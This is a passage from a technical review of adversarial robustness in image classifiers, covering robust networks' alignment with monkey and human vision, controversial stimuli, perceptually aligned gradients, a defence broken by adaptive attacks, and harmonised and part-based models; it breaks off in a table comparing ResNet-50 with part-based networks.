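Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied a similar test to the brain in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They developed a way to attack the activity of neurons in the visual systems of monkeys, and found that the neurons were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as the units of robustly trained networks. This makes the two look more alike, but it undermines the idea that copying the brain's representations would make a network much more robust than adversarial training does. It doesn't show that monkeys would misidentify the objects, since what an animal sees depends on many neurons together. Gaziv, DiCarlo and others later extended this kind of control to whole populations of high-level neurons in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population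 activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025).

*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* (Prince, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one as models of neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. In the usual comparison, which fits a weighted sum of each network's features to responses to photographs, the two networks predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well. The researchers then used each fitted model to make a series of images that should raise a neuron's activity step by step, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The neurons reliably followed the robust network's predictions, and the two networks differed dramatically in how well they could control the neurons.

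A model can predict a neuron's responses well but still be poor at designing images to control them. Suppose a neuron's response equals a feature $a$, while the fitted model predicts $a + 5b$, where $b$ is a faint, fine-grained pattern unrelated to $a$. Across photographs, $a$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $b$ has one of only 0.01, so the model still explains 99.75% of the variation in the neuron's response. If the model is then used to design an image, the most efficient way to raise its prediction is to change $b$ five times as much as $a$. The prediction then rises 26 times as much as the neuron's actual response. Adversarial training discourages reliance on patterns like $b$, because an attacker could exploit them in the same way.

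The available results fit this account. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, which analyses the problem with linear regression, notes that networks which failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. A related abstract from the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* reports that a robust ResNet and a robust vision transformer both steered neurons as intended, with correlations between intended and actual responses above 0.8 for some recording channels. A fuller study by Prince, Wang and colleagues in 2026 also found stronger control with robust networks.

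### Images made to split robust classifiers

All these experiments could succeed even if robust networks and people shared some features but placed the boundaries between categories differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan, tests these boundaries directly. It uses controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two classifiers confidently disagree, so at least one classifier must also disagree with any given person about each image.

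Golan and others had tried this on small images in 2020 by adjusting pixels. When a robust classifier disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to side with the robust one. When two robust classifiers disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. The new study avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes:

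1. Choose two of four robust ImageNet classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other.
2. Describe a picture by 130 numbers, of which 128 control its appearance and two control the mixture of the two classes.
3. Generate a batch of 22 pictures and score each with $-\log p_1(A) - \log p_2(B)$, where $p_1(A)$ and $p_2(B)$ are the probabilities that the classifiers give to their own target classes.
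4. Use the scores to choose the next batch, for up to 500 rounds.

The score is low only if both classifiers are confident in their targets. If each gives its target a probability of 90%, the score is 0.21, but if one gives 99% and the other only 10%, it is 2.31. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it. With eight classes, there are 56 ways to assign two different targets to a pair of classifiers, and four classifiers make six pairs. Taking the three most controversial images for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

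Sixty people then chose between the two target classes for 168 images each, with no time limit. Ten people judged every image.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split two others | 64.6–72.0% |
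| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The noise ceiling estimates the best score possible when people disagree. Its lower bound is the score from predicting each person's choice using the majority of the other nine, and its upper bound uses the majority of all ten. With two options and ten people, the bounds differ only when an image splits people five to five. The majority of the other nine is then always the answer the person didn't choose, so the prediction scores zero, while the full group is tied and scores half a point.

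The four classifiers' scores have to average about 50% whatever people choose, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers and each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have stood out. If it had matched people as well as the ceiling allows, it would have scored about 86% and the other three about 38% on average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. In the real data, no classifier scored significantly higher than the others. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

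A classifier did much better on images designed to make two other classifiers disagree, so a large part of each mismatch is specific to the classifier under attack. Feather's team found the same with metamers. Testing a network with images made for other networks will therefore miss many of its own errors. People may have similar individual weaknesses that no experiment can target directly.

The 17 other classifiers give a fairer measure of the general gap, because nobody had designed the images to fool them in particular. They agreed with individual people 14 points less often than people agreed with one another. Even this gap may be larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the 17 were trained similarly to the four and the researchers had selected images on which such classifiers disagree.

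Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones were not significantly closer to people, although a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate relationship. The experiment is strong evidence that robust classifiers' category boundaries differ from people's. But it included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries closer to people's or further away.

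### Robust and ordinary networks on the same tests

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks with people, using photographs and drawings altered in 17 ways. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more human-like in some ways and less so in others. In the shape-bias test, the ordinary network chose shape over texture 17.4% of the time and the adversarially trained one 43.1%, while people chose shape 77.6% of the time. The adversarially trained network's mistakes also matched people's somewhat better. But on images with reduced contrast, its accuracy was only 29.3%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary network and 66.1% for people. It also did worse than the ordinary network on noisy images, where people did better than either.

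Comparisons with the brain also give conflicting results. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, looked only at the information needed to separate two categories. With cars and planes, for example, they found the direction in a network's activations that best separates the two and recorded how far each image lies along it. They did the same for a monkey's neurons. The decision variable correlation is the correlation between the two sets of positions within each category, corrected for noise in the recordings. It is high when the cars that lie closest to the planes along the network's direction also lie closest to them along the monkey's.

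In recordings from IT and V4, a middle stage of the visual system, two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The average correlation between monkeys and networks was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine robust ones. Yet the robust networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another, despite their different architectures. Adversarial training seems to lead networks towards a common solution that is no closer to the monkeys'. The exact values are uncertain because there were only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, but the data show no sign of the improvement one might expect from the control experiments.

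In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) found that all four robust versions of CLIP they tested improved brain decoding over the original. They trained a linear model to predict CLIP's representation of a photograph from the brain scan of a person looking at it, then picked the test photograph whose representation was closest to the prediction. With ordinary CLIP, this identified the right photograph 20% of the time in a test set of 982. Switching to a robust version, with everything else the same, raised the figure to 33%.

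This can't be just because robust representations are easier to predict. Bok and colleagues also compared the patterns of similarity between photographs in the scans with those in CLIP, without the prediction step, and the match rose from 0.285 to 0.425. However, they had no version of CLIP with the same additional training but without the attacks, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself. Brain scans also average over many neurons, which may raise the match for any representation that drops fine detail.

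Qian and colleagues point out that two systems can agree on the overall pattern of similarities but disagree on the features that decide a category, or the reverse. This may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, although they also used different species, recordings and networks.

Robust networks also respond to video more as people do, according to *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*. As a scene changes, the list of pixel values follows a very crooked path from frame to frame, and earlier experiments had found that the path is straighter in human perception. If $v_t$ is the change in a network's activations between two successive frames, the curvature at that point is the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$:

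$$c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Steps in the same direction have an angle of zero between them, and a right-angled turn gives 90 degrees. In ordinary image classifiers, the path through the final representation was usually more crooked than the path through the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier had a straighter path than its ordinary counterpart, and in most of them the path was also straighter than the one through the pixels. Networks designed to withstand blur, noise and similar damage did not show this straightening.

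The straightness of a network's path through a video is weaker evidence of human likeness than agreement with people about categories. Training a network to keep its output stable under small perturbations may smooth this path whether or not the network uses the features people use. The effect also disappeared in networks trained to outline objects or predict the next frame, tasks for which a straight path is not useful.

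### How both sets of results can be true

Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images. For example, a row of pictures might change gradually from a lion at 0 to a garbage truck at 1, with all the training photographs below 0.2 or above 0.8. If an attacker can move a picture by up to 0.1, a classifier is perfectly robust on these photographs wherever it puts its boundary between 0.3 and 0.7.

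Suppose classifier A puts the boundary at 0.35, classifier B at 0.65, and people at 0.5. All three agree on every photograph, and for all three, moving a picture to the right makes it more like a truck. A change designed with either classifier will therefore push people's judgements in the intended direction, as in the steering experiments. But the classifiers disagree on every picture between 0.35 and 0.65. People agree with B below 0.5 and with A above it, so each classifier matches them on about half of these pictures, as in the experiment with controversial stimuli.

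Real networks are more complicated than this, since Engstrom and colleagues found effects far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. Adversarial training evidently changes how a network responds to unfamiliar images, but not precisely enough to give it human category boundaries.

The studies also use different standards. Most of the favourable ones test whether a robust network is closer to people than an ordinary network is, while Reznik and colleagues test whether it is as close as another person. A network can meet the first standard without meeting the second. This difference doesn't explain the results for decision variable correlations, where robust networks had no advantage over ordinary ones, so any gain in human likeness depends on what researchers measure.

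Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, as well as which label to give them. That would give a network some guidance about pictures between or beyond its training photographs. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such classifiers had predicted people's choices on controversial images better than standard classifiers did, but nobody has yet tested whether they have more human-like decision boundaries on ImageNet.

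## Are classifiers with human-readable gradients robust?

Adversarial training also changes how a network's input gradients look. The largest entries in an input gradient mark the pixels that most affect the classification. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like static, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the objects.

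Their explanation is that a network trained to ignore changes people don't notice has to rely on robust features, such as an object's outline. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that robust classifiers' gradients cluster much closer to zero than those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that robust networks also effectively ignore many pixels.

Methods other than adversarial training can also produce human-readable gradients. Kaur and colleagues found them in a ResNet-50 with randomised smoothing. When they altered photographs towards another class, heavy smoothing noise tended to produce one coherent object, while light noise tended to produce scattered parts of it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more focused gradients in networks that limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, a design originally meant for robustness.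 However, Kaur's pictures needed changes with an ℓ2 size of 40, far outside any region that smoothing certifies, so they show where the gradients lead over a long distance.

### Training for readable gradients without attacks

To test the converse, researchers need a network that has readable gradients but has never trained on attacked images. Ganz and colleagues trained such networks by adding a second term to the usual loss:

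$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\; g_k(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, and $g_k$ is a target gradient, an image of the change that should raise that score. The cosine is 1 when the gradient of $f_k$ points the same way as $g_k$, whatever their lengths. The new term therefore doesn't require smaller gradients, which earlier work had already used to make networks more robust.

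Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them subtract the current image from a picture of class $k$, which can be one arbitrary training image, the class average, or the most similar image from that class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which can estimate the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(k\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid k) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

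Subtracting the direction "more like an image" from "more like an image of a horse" leaves the part specific to horses. None of the four methods takes gradients from a robust network, which would have introduced adversarial training indirectly.

The table shows their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (0.5) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (8/255) |
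|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every target made the network much more robust than ordinary training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training photographs, the diffusion targets beat adversarial training by 43.5% to 28.3% at 4/255. But adversarial training needs a lot of data, so STL is close to the worst case for it. The CIFAR-10 baselines are also far below the 74% that the best networks reach.

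The results show no clear sign of gradient masking, although a loss that manipulates gradients could easily cause it. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the perturbation budgets, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 30.4% under ℓ2 and from 24.0% to 1.9% under ℓ∞, as it should if the attack is working. However, AutoAttack is not adaptive, so an attack designed for this defence would be a better test.

It is less clear that readability made the network more robust. In support of the claim, a higher λ increased both readability and robustness. But targets based on one arbitrary image, which look like double exposures, gave higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than class averages or similar images did. The comparison also lacks a control with equally smooth but meaningless targets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shaping gradients can make a network more robust, but weaker evidence that the gradients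 have to make sense to people.

The extra term also helped adversarially trained networks. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 43.5% to 45.8%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which the training hadn't used, rose from 57.4% to 62.7%.

### The off-manifold explanation

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain the link through geometry. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. From a photograph of a dog, a few directions, such as turning the dog's head, stay on this surface, but nearly all others lead off it, towards images that look like static.

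Suppose someone adds faint random noise $u$ with standard deviation σ to the photograph. A class score $f$ changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise contains only directions that lead off the surface, the average is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient in those directions. Dividing one by the other gives

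$$\frac{\text{mean squared change from off-surface noise}}{\text{mean squared change from all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity that is to unnatural changes, and the right side is the share of its gradient that looks like static. If the gradient's components have length 3 along the surface and 4 perpendicular to it, both shares are 4²/(3² + 4²) = 16/25, or 64%. Reducing the 4 to 1 lowers both to 10%.

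Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart. It can lose the rest without losing accuracy, so the rest should fall first. When Srinivas's team strengthened the penalty on CIFAR-10, sensitivity to off-surface noise did fall first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled a diffusion model's when the penalty was of intermediate strength and became less readable as it grew stronger, so a network with unreadable gradients isn't necessarily fragile.

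Staying on the surface isn't quite enough to make a gradient readable, because the background of a photograph is natural too. The team proves that an ideal classifier's gradient also leaves out whatever carries no information about the label. They hypothesise that people find such gradients readable, and support this with experiments.

In their smallest experiment, Ganz and colleagues replaced images with points on a straight line in a plane, in clusters that alternated between two classes. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close beside the line, and a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. When the network's gradients were trained to match targets pointing to the nearest example of each class, the boundary moved away from the line and accuracy under attack was 75.5%.

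This explanation still doesn't guarantee robustness, because the equation describes random noise of vanishing size, while an attacker looks for the worst change at a finite distance. For example, a classifier could have the score $x_1 - 1000x_2^2$, with all natural images at $x_2 = 0$. The gradient at those images is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the surface. But for an image at $x_1 = 1$, moving $x_2$ by 0.04 takes the score from 1 to −0.6 and changes the label.

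### A readable defence that failed

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. Their defence imitates human eyes, which constantly make tiny movements and see less detail away from the centre of vision, so the brain classifies an object from many slightly different views. They shrank each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged the copies back to full size and stacked them with the original. They added random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and trained a network to classify the stack at once.

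They also trained simple classifiers on the network's intermediate layers, and most of these still gave the right answer when an attack made the final output wrong. To combine the predictions from these layers and from separate networks, they used a rule called CrossMax, which stops any one predictor from dominating.

For example, three networks might score an image (4, 2), (3, 2) and (0, 20) for "cat" and "dog", where the third network has been attacked. A plain average favours "dog" by 8 to 2.3. CrossMax first subtracts each network's highest score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which is zero for both, and takes the median. "Cat" wins by 0 to −1. CrossMax takes the third-highest value instead of the median when it combines layers of one network.

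Without any adversarial training, the strongest version scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 score was five points above that of the best network in the ranking. Taking 400 gradient steps from a plain grey image towards "apple" produced a recognisable apple. An attack on a photograph of a cloud turned the white of the cloud into snow on a mountain.

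The tests themselves gave reasons for doubt. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so it could be off by about eight points either way by chance. Both headline figures also came from feeding the attacked images back to a network that draws fresh noise each time, which gives a misclassified image another chance to be classified correctly. The same results table lists 68.75% for CIFAR-10 and 37.3% for CIFAR-100 after the last attack, and 37.3% would not have been a record.

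In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then showed that the noise and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradients. In the cat and dog example, the "dog" score depends only on the second network, so its gradient carries no information about the first. Once the attacker has raised that score enough, it can come to depend on a different network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this switching as an advantage. Jie Zhang's team used standard adaptive techniques against masked gradients and refined each perturbation over up to 20 rounds.

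Their first results put robust accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified a mistake. In each round, the attack applied its limit of 8/255 relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged and corrected the error.

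| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Jie Zhang and colleagues, before their adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| Jie Zhang and colleagues, corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's own adaptive attack | not reported | over 20% (preliminary) |

Fort objects that the attackers used a weak demonstration version, and the CIFAR-100 figure of over 20% is for a stronger one that combines all 54 layers of its network. That may well be right, but the figure still supports little of the original claim, since the best adversarially trained network keeps about 43% accuracy.

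Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly picked the same labels as the network, "road" for an altered house and "mountain" for an altered sea. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images make this plausible for a minority of cases, but the two pictures from the lecture are too few to show how much of the lost accuracy it explains.

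### What readable gradients are evidence of

Tsipras and colleagues had taken meaningful gradients as a sign that a network's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking, but the failed defence had both readable gradients and severe masking. A network can have both because the two properties concern different sizes of image change. The cloud became a mountain under a limit of 128/255, 16 times the standard limit of 8/255, and the noise in the gradients can average out over many steps. Finding the one damaging change within 8/255 takes much more accurate local information.

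Readability also depends on how the researcher makes the picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, building the perturbation as a sum of layers from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, with random shifts and noise. The images looked like the target classes, although the classifiers had no defence. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) pursues the same idea of generating images from models trained only to discriminate. In the multi-resolution defence, the small copies of the image automatically add smooth, coarse patches to the gradient, which probably explains some of the gradient's readability. The defence produced clearer pictures than the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, although that network is two or three times as robust under the adaptive attacks.

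Another objection comes from a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret, cited in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), that someone can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so every probability and every adversarial example stays the same. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of the added function, which could be a drawing of anything. However, one shared function can't completely satisfy the loss used by Ganz and colleagues, because that loss sets a different target for each class.

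The evidence that robust classifiers have readable gradients is stronger than the evidence for the converse. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct what its training data looked like. More robust networks generally had more recognisable structure in these gradients and leaked more about their training data. Gradient structure and leakage corresponded only loosely, because some networks that leaked little under a standard attack also had structured gradients.

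A readable gradient is therefore reasonable evidence that a network has some robustness, but not that it has much. Under attack, the networks trained towards diffusion targets kept 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the multi-resolution defence kept 11%, about the same as ME-Net's underlying network. Ordinary networks keep none at the same attack budget. But we can't distinguish a network at 11% from the best adversarially trained ones, at about 74%, by looking at their gradients, so a defence with readable gradients needs testing with an adaptive attack as much as any other.

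## Does training on the shapes, parts and regions people use help?

Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have gradients that look like objects, without asking people which parts of a photograph matter. Other researchers have asked people, or measured which cues they rely on, and trained networks to use the same cues. This should help defend against attacks if they exploit non-robust features that people ignore.

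### Matching where people look

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used importance maps from an online game called ClickMe. A player selects the regions of a photograph that best identify the object, and a neural network tries to name the object from those regions, shown on a blank canvas. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player selected it. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs. For animals, players mostly chose parts of the face, and for other objects they chose functional parts, such as the blade of a shovel.

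Fel and colleagues used each network's input gradient as its importance map and compared these maps with the human ones for 84 networks. The closest match, from DenseNet121, was 38% as good as the match between two groups of people. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 matched people less well. Half of the 84 networks did no better than using the average human map, which is concentrated near the centre, for every photograph.

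To improve the match, Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, which adds a second term to the classification loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| z\big(P_i(g(x))\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \Big\|_2$$

Here $g(x)$ is the network's map for image $x$, and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so the maps have to match in broad areas as well as details. The function $z$ subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights.

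Suppose a photograph has four regions, with human importance of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Standardising this map and removing the negative values gives (1.71, 0, 0, 0). Processing a network's gradients of 1, 1, 4 and 2 the same way gives (0, 0, 1.63, 0), a distance of 2.37 from the human map. Gradients of 8, 2, 1 and 1 would match the human map exactly, and so would gradients of 800, 200, 100 and 100. With the larger gradients, however, a perturbation one-hundredth as large would change the score by the same amount.

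The harmonizer therefore doesn't require smaller gradients. It also trains the network to be sensitive to particular pixels, but not to particular patterns in them, because a human map has only one number per pixel. A network that recognises a monkey from faint, fine-grained patterns in its face could still match the human map perfectly.

Harmonising could still help indirectly. In the earlier linear example, with 150,528 colour values and weights of 0.01, changing each value by one step moves the score by 5.9. If only the values on the face, a tenth of the total, had any weight, the same change would move the score by 0.59. This advantage would disappear if the remaining weights grew enough to compensate.

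Harmonising a network changes which image regions it relies on. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that harmonising a vision transformer raised its match with the regions people use from 28.7% to 72.6%.

### Attacks on harmonised networks

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks, including 14 harmonised ones and four adversarially trained ResNet-50s. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's label. They call the average size of these perturbations the network's perturbation tolerance. They also measured how closely each perturbation's pattern matched the human importance map.

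More accurate networks had a higher tolerance to attacks (rank correlation 0.70), but attacks on them matched the human maps less well (correlation −0.53). The most accurate network, a version of EVA with 89.57% accuracy, had a match score of −0.15, and attacks on it mainly changed the background. MixNet-L, with 78.98% accuracy, had a match score of 0.38.

Harmonised networks did well on both measures. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Attacks on harmonised networks might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks would affect people too and so no longer serve their purpose. But they didn't test this on people, and a perturbation on the face can be as faint as one in the background.

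The close match between attacks and human maps is also partly a direct result of the training, so it mainly confirms that the training worked. The harmonizer trains a network's gradients to be largest where people clicked, and an ℓ2 PGD perturbation is essentially a sum of gradients.

The tolerance figures are less certain because the attack was weak, with only three steps compared with 100 in each Auto-PGD run in AutoAttack. Linsley and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which their attack worked, but a better attack may work at a much smaller one. They also tested 100 networks on 100 photographs with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the resulting tolerances had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the original ones. This suggests that the order of the networks is roughly right, but it doesn't show that the tolerances themselves are accurate. They did not run AutoAttack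 or any gradient-free attack.

Other details make the figures hard to interpret:

- The search covered budgets from 0.001 to 10, but both ResNet-50 averages are above 10, so the budgets and distances must be in different units.
- The ℓ2 norm favours networks that take larger images. EVA takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, where the same change to every colour value has an ℓ2 size 1.5 times as large as at 224 by 224. Linsley and colleagues found a similar trend with ℓ∞ attacks, though, so image size can't explain all of it.
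- They trained unharmonised controls for four other architectures but not for the ResNet-50. Its tolerance may partly come from the rest of the training recipe, which included blending pairs of images.

*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later version that Feng, Linsley and colleagues presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, gives adversarial training more credit. It reports that both adversarial training and harmonising make networks more tolerant of attacks and bring the attacks closer to the features people use. It claims that harmonising has the advantage of preserving accuracy on ordinary images. The abstract describes the test as a standard "minimum-norm" metric. This would also fit the three-step attack with its search over budgets, so it doesn't establish that the attack became stronger.

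### Recognising objects from their parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built human knowledge into the classifier's structure as well as its training:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel as background or as one of a set of parts, such as the head, body, feet or tail of a four-legged animal.
2. The classifier shrinks the resulting map of each part to a grid of 4 by 4.
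3. A tiny network chooses the class from these grids, without seeing the image itself.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors in the predicted class and in the predicted part labels. The main dataset, Part-ImageNet, has 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes, such as reptiles and quadrupeds.

An attacker can fool the classifier by fooling its segmentation network, without redrawing the animal's parts. When that network had only ordinary training, a PGD attack reduced its accuracy at labelling pixels to below 10%. The table shows AutoAttack results for the whole classifier at a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice what RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

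| Network | Training | Labels used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | Class | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Part-based | Ordinary | Class and parts | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | Class | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part-based | Adversarial | Class | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part-based | Adversarial | Class and object outline | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part-based | Adversarial | Class and parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |

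The part labels gave no robustness without adversarial training. When combined with adversarial training, they raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points but barely changed robust accuracy. Most of that gain doesn't depend on parts, because labelling only the whole object's outline raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points.

Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 18.2 points but the part-based network's by only 9.6. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that some of this retained accuracy can be exchanged for robustness by using TRADES, a training method whose constant β controls the balance between the two. At 88.7% clean accuracy, the part-based network had 33.0% robust accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 18.2%. At 83.4%, the figures were 38.0% and 31.2%. The advantage shrank as robustness increased, and the highest robust accuracies the two types of network reached at any setting differed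 by only about two points. The comparison with and without part labels used PGD training, so it doesn't show how much of the TRADES gain comes from the labels and how much from the architecture.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the defence fairly thoroughly. They designed attacks that first fooled the segmentation network and then used the result as a starting point for attacking the whole classifier, but none was stronger than AutoAttack. Accuracy fell below 2% at a perturbation budget of 32/255, as it should if the gradients are useful to an attacker. When attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded, the predicted parts usually kept their shapes, but the network assigned them to the wrong kind of object.

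Some theory supports using more detailed labels. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies how gradient descent can lead a neuron to combine several features, which an attacker can exploit. It finds that finer-grained labels improve robustness. The zeros in the table suggest that, on real photographs, this effect is too weak to protect against attacks with a standard perturbation budget without adversarial training.

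Another part-based classifier, ROCK, also checks whether the parts it finds fit together according to human-written rules. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that ROCK's designers found it much more robust than conventional defences. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) cautions that one of ROCK's steps has no usable derivative, so the tests may have overestimated its robustness. It adds that researchers had tested both ROCK and Sitawarin's networks only on small datasets, because part labels were scarce.

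### Recognising objects from named concepts

A concept-based classifier first predicts named properties, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and then uses them to choose the class. People can read the list of properties and see why the classifier chose "zebra". But a neural network predicts those properties, and naming its outputs doesn't make them harder for an attacker to change.

Requiring several properties to agree adds less protection than one might expect, because a single perturbation can change them all. Suppose three linear detectors each have 150,528 weights of size 0.01, with signs unrelated across detectors. The attacker changes each colour value in the direction that pushes at least two detectors towards the wrong answer. For any one detector, about three quarters of these changes help the attack and the rest oppose it, so its score moves by half the maximum. Changing every value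 by one step moves each score by 2.95, just enough to flip all three detectors if each had 95% confidence. Fooling all three therefore takes only about twice the budget needed to fool one.

As with parts, a designer can train the concept predictor adversarially. A fair test would then compare the resulting model with an ordinary classifier that had the same adversarial training, and with the same architecture trained without concept labels.

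### Shape instead of texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, popularised the test that pairs a cat's outline with elephant skin. Style transfer creates these cue-conflict images by repainting one picture with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 gave the cat-elephant image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri (a lemur) and 9.6% of being a black swan, leaving almost no probability for any kind of cat.

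The same method can produce training data. Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs, each repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the label but the outline still does. A ResNet-50 trained on these images learned to rely on shape. It was also more robust to ordinary distortions such as noise, which is the kind of robustness mentioned in the paper's full title.

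Training on randomly repainted images helps a network handle textures it is likely to encounter, while an attacker looks for the worst possible change. The part-based networks are a good test of whether robustness to likely changes also brings robustness to attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues gave two versions of the part-based design ordinary training and compared them with a ResNet-50 on altered images.

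| Test | ResNet-50 | Part-based networks |
|---|---|---|
| Textures replaced | 40.6% | 44.7–45.7% |
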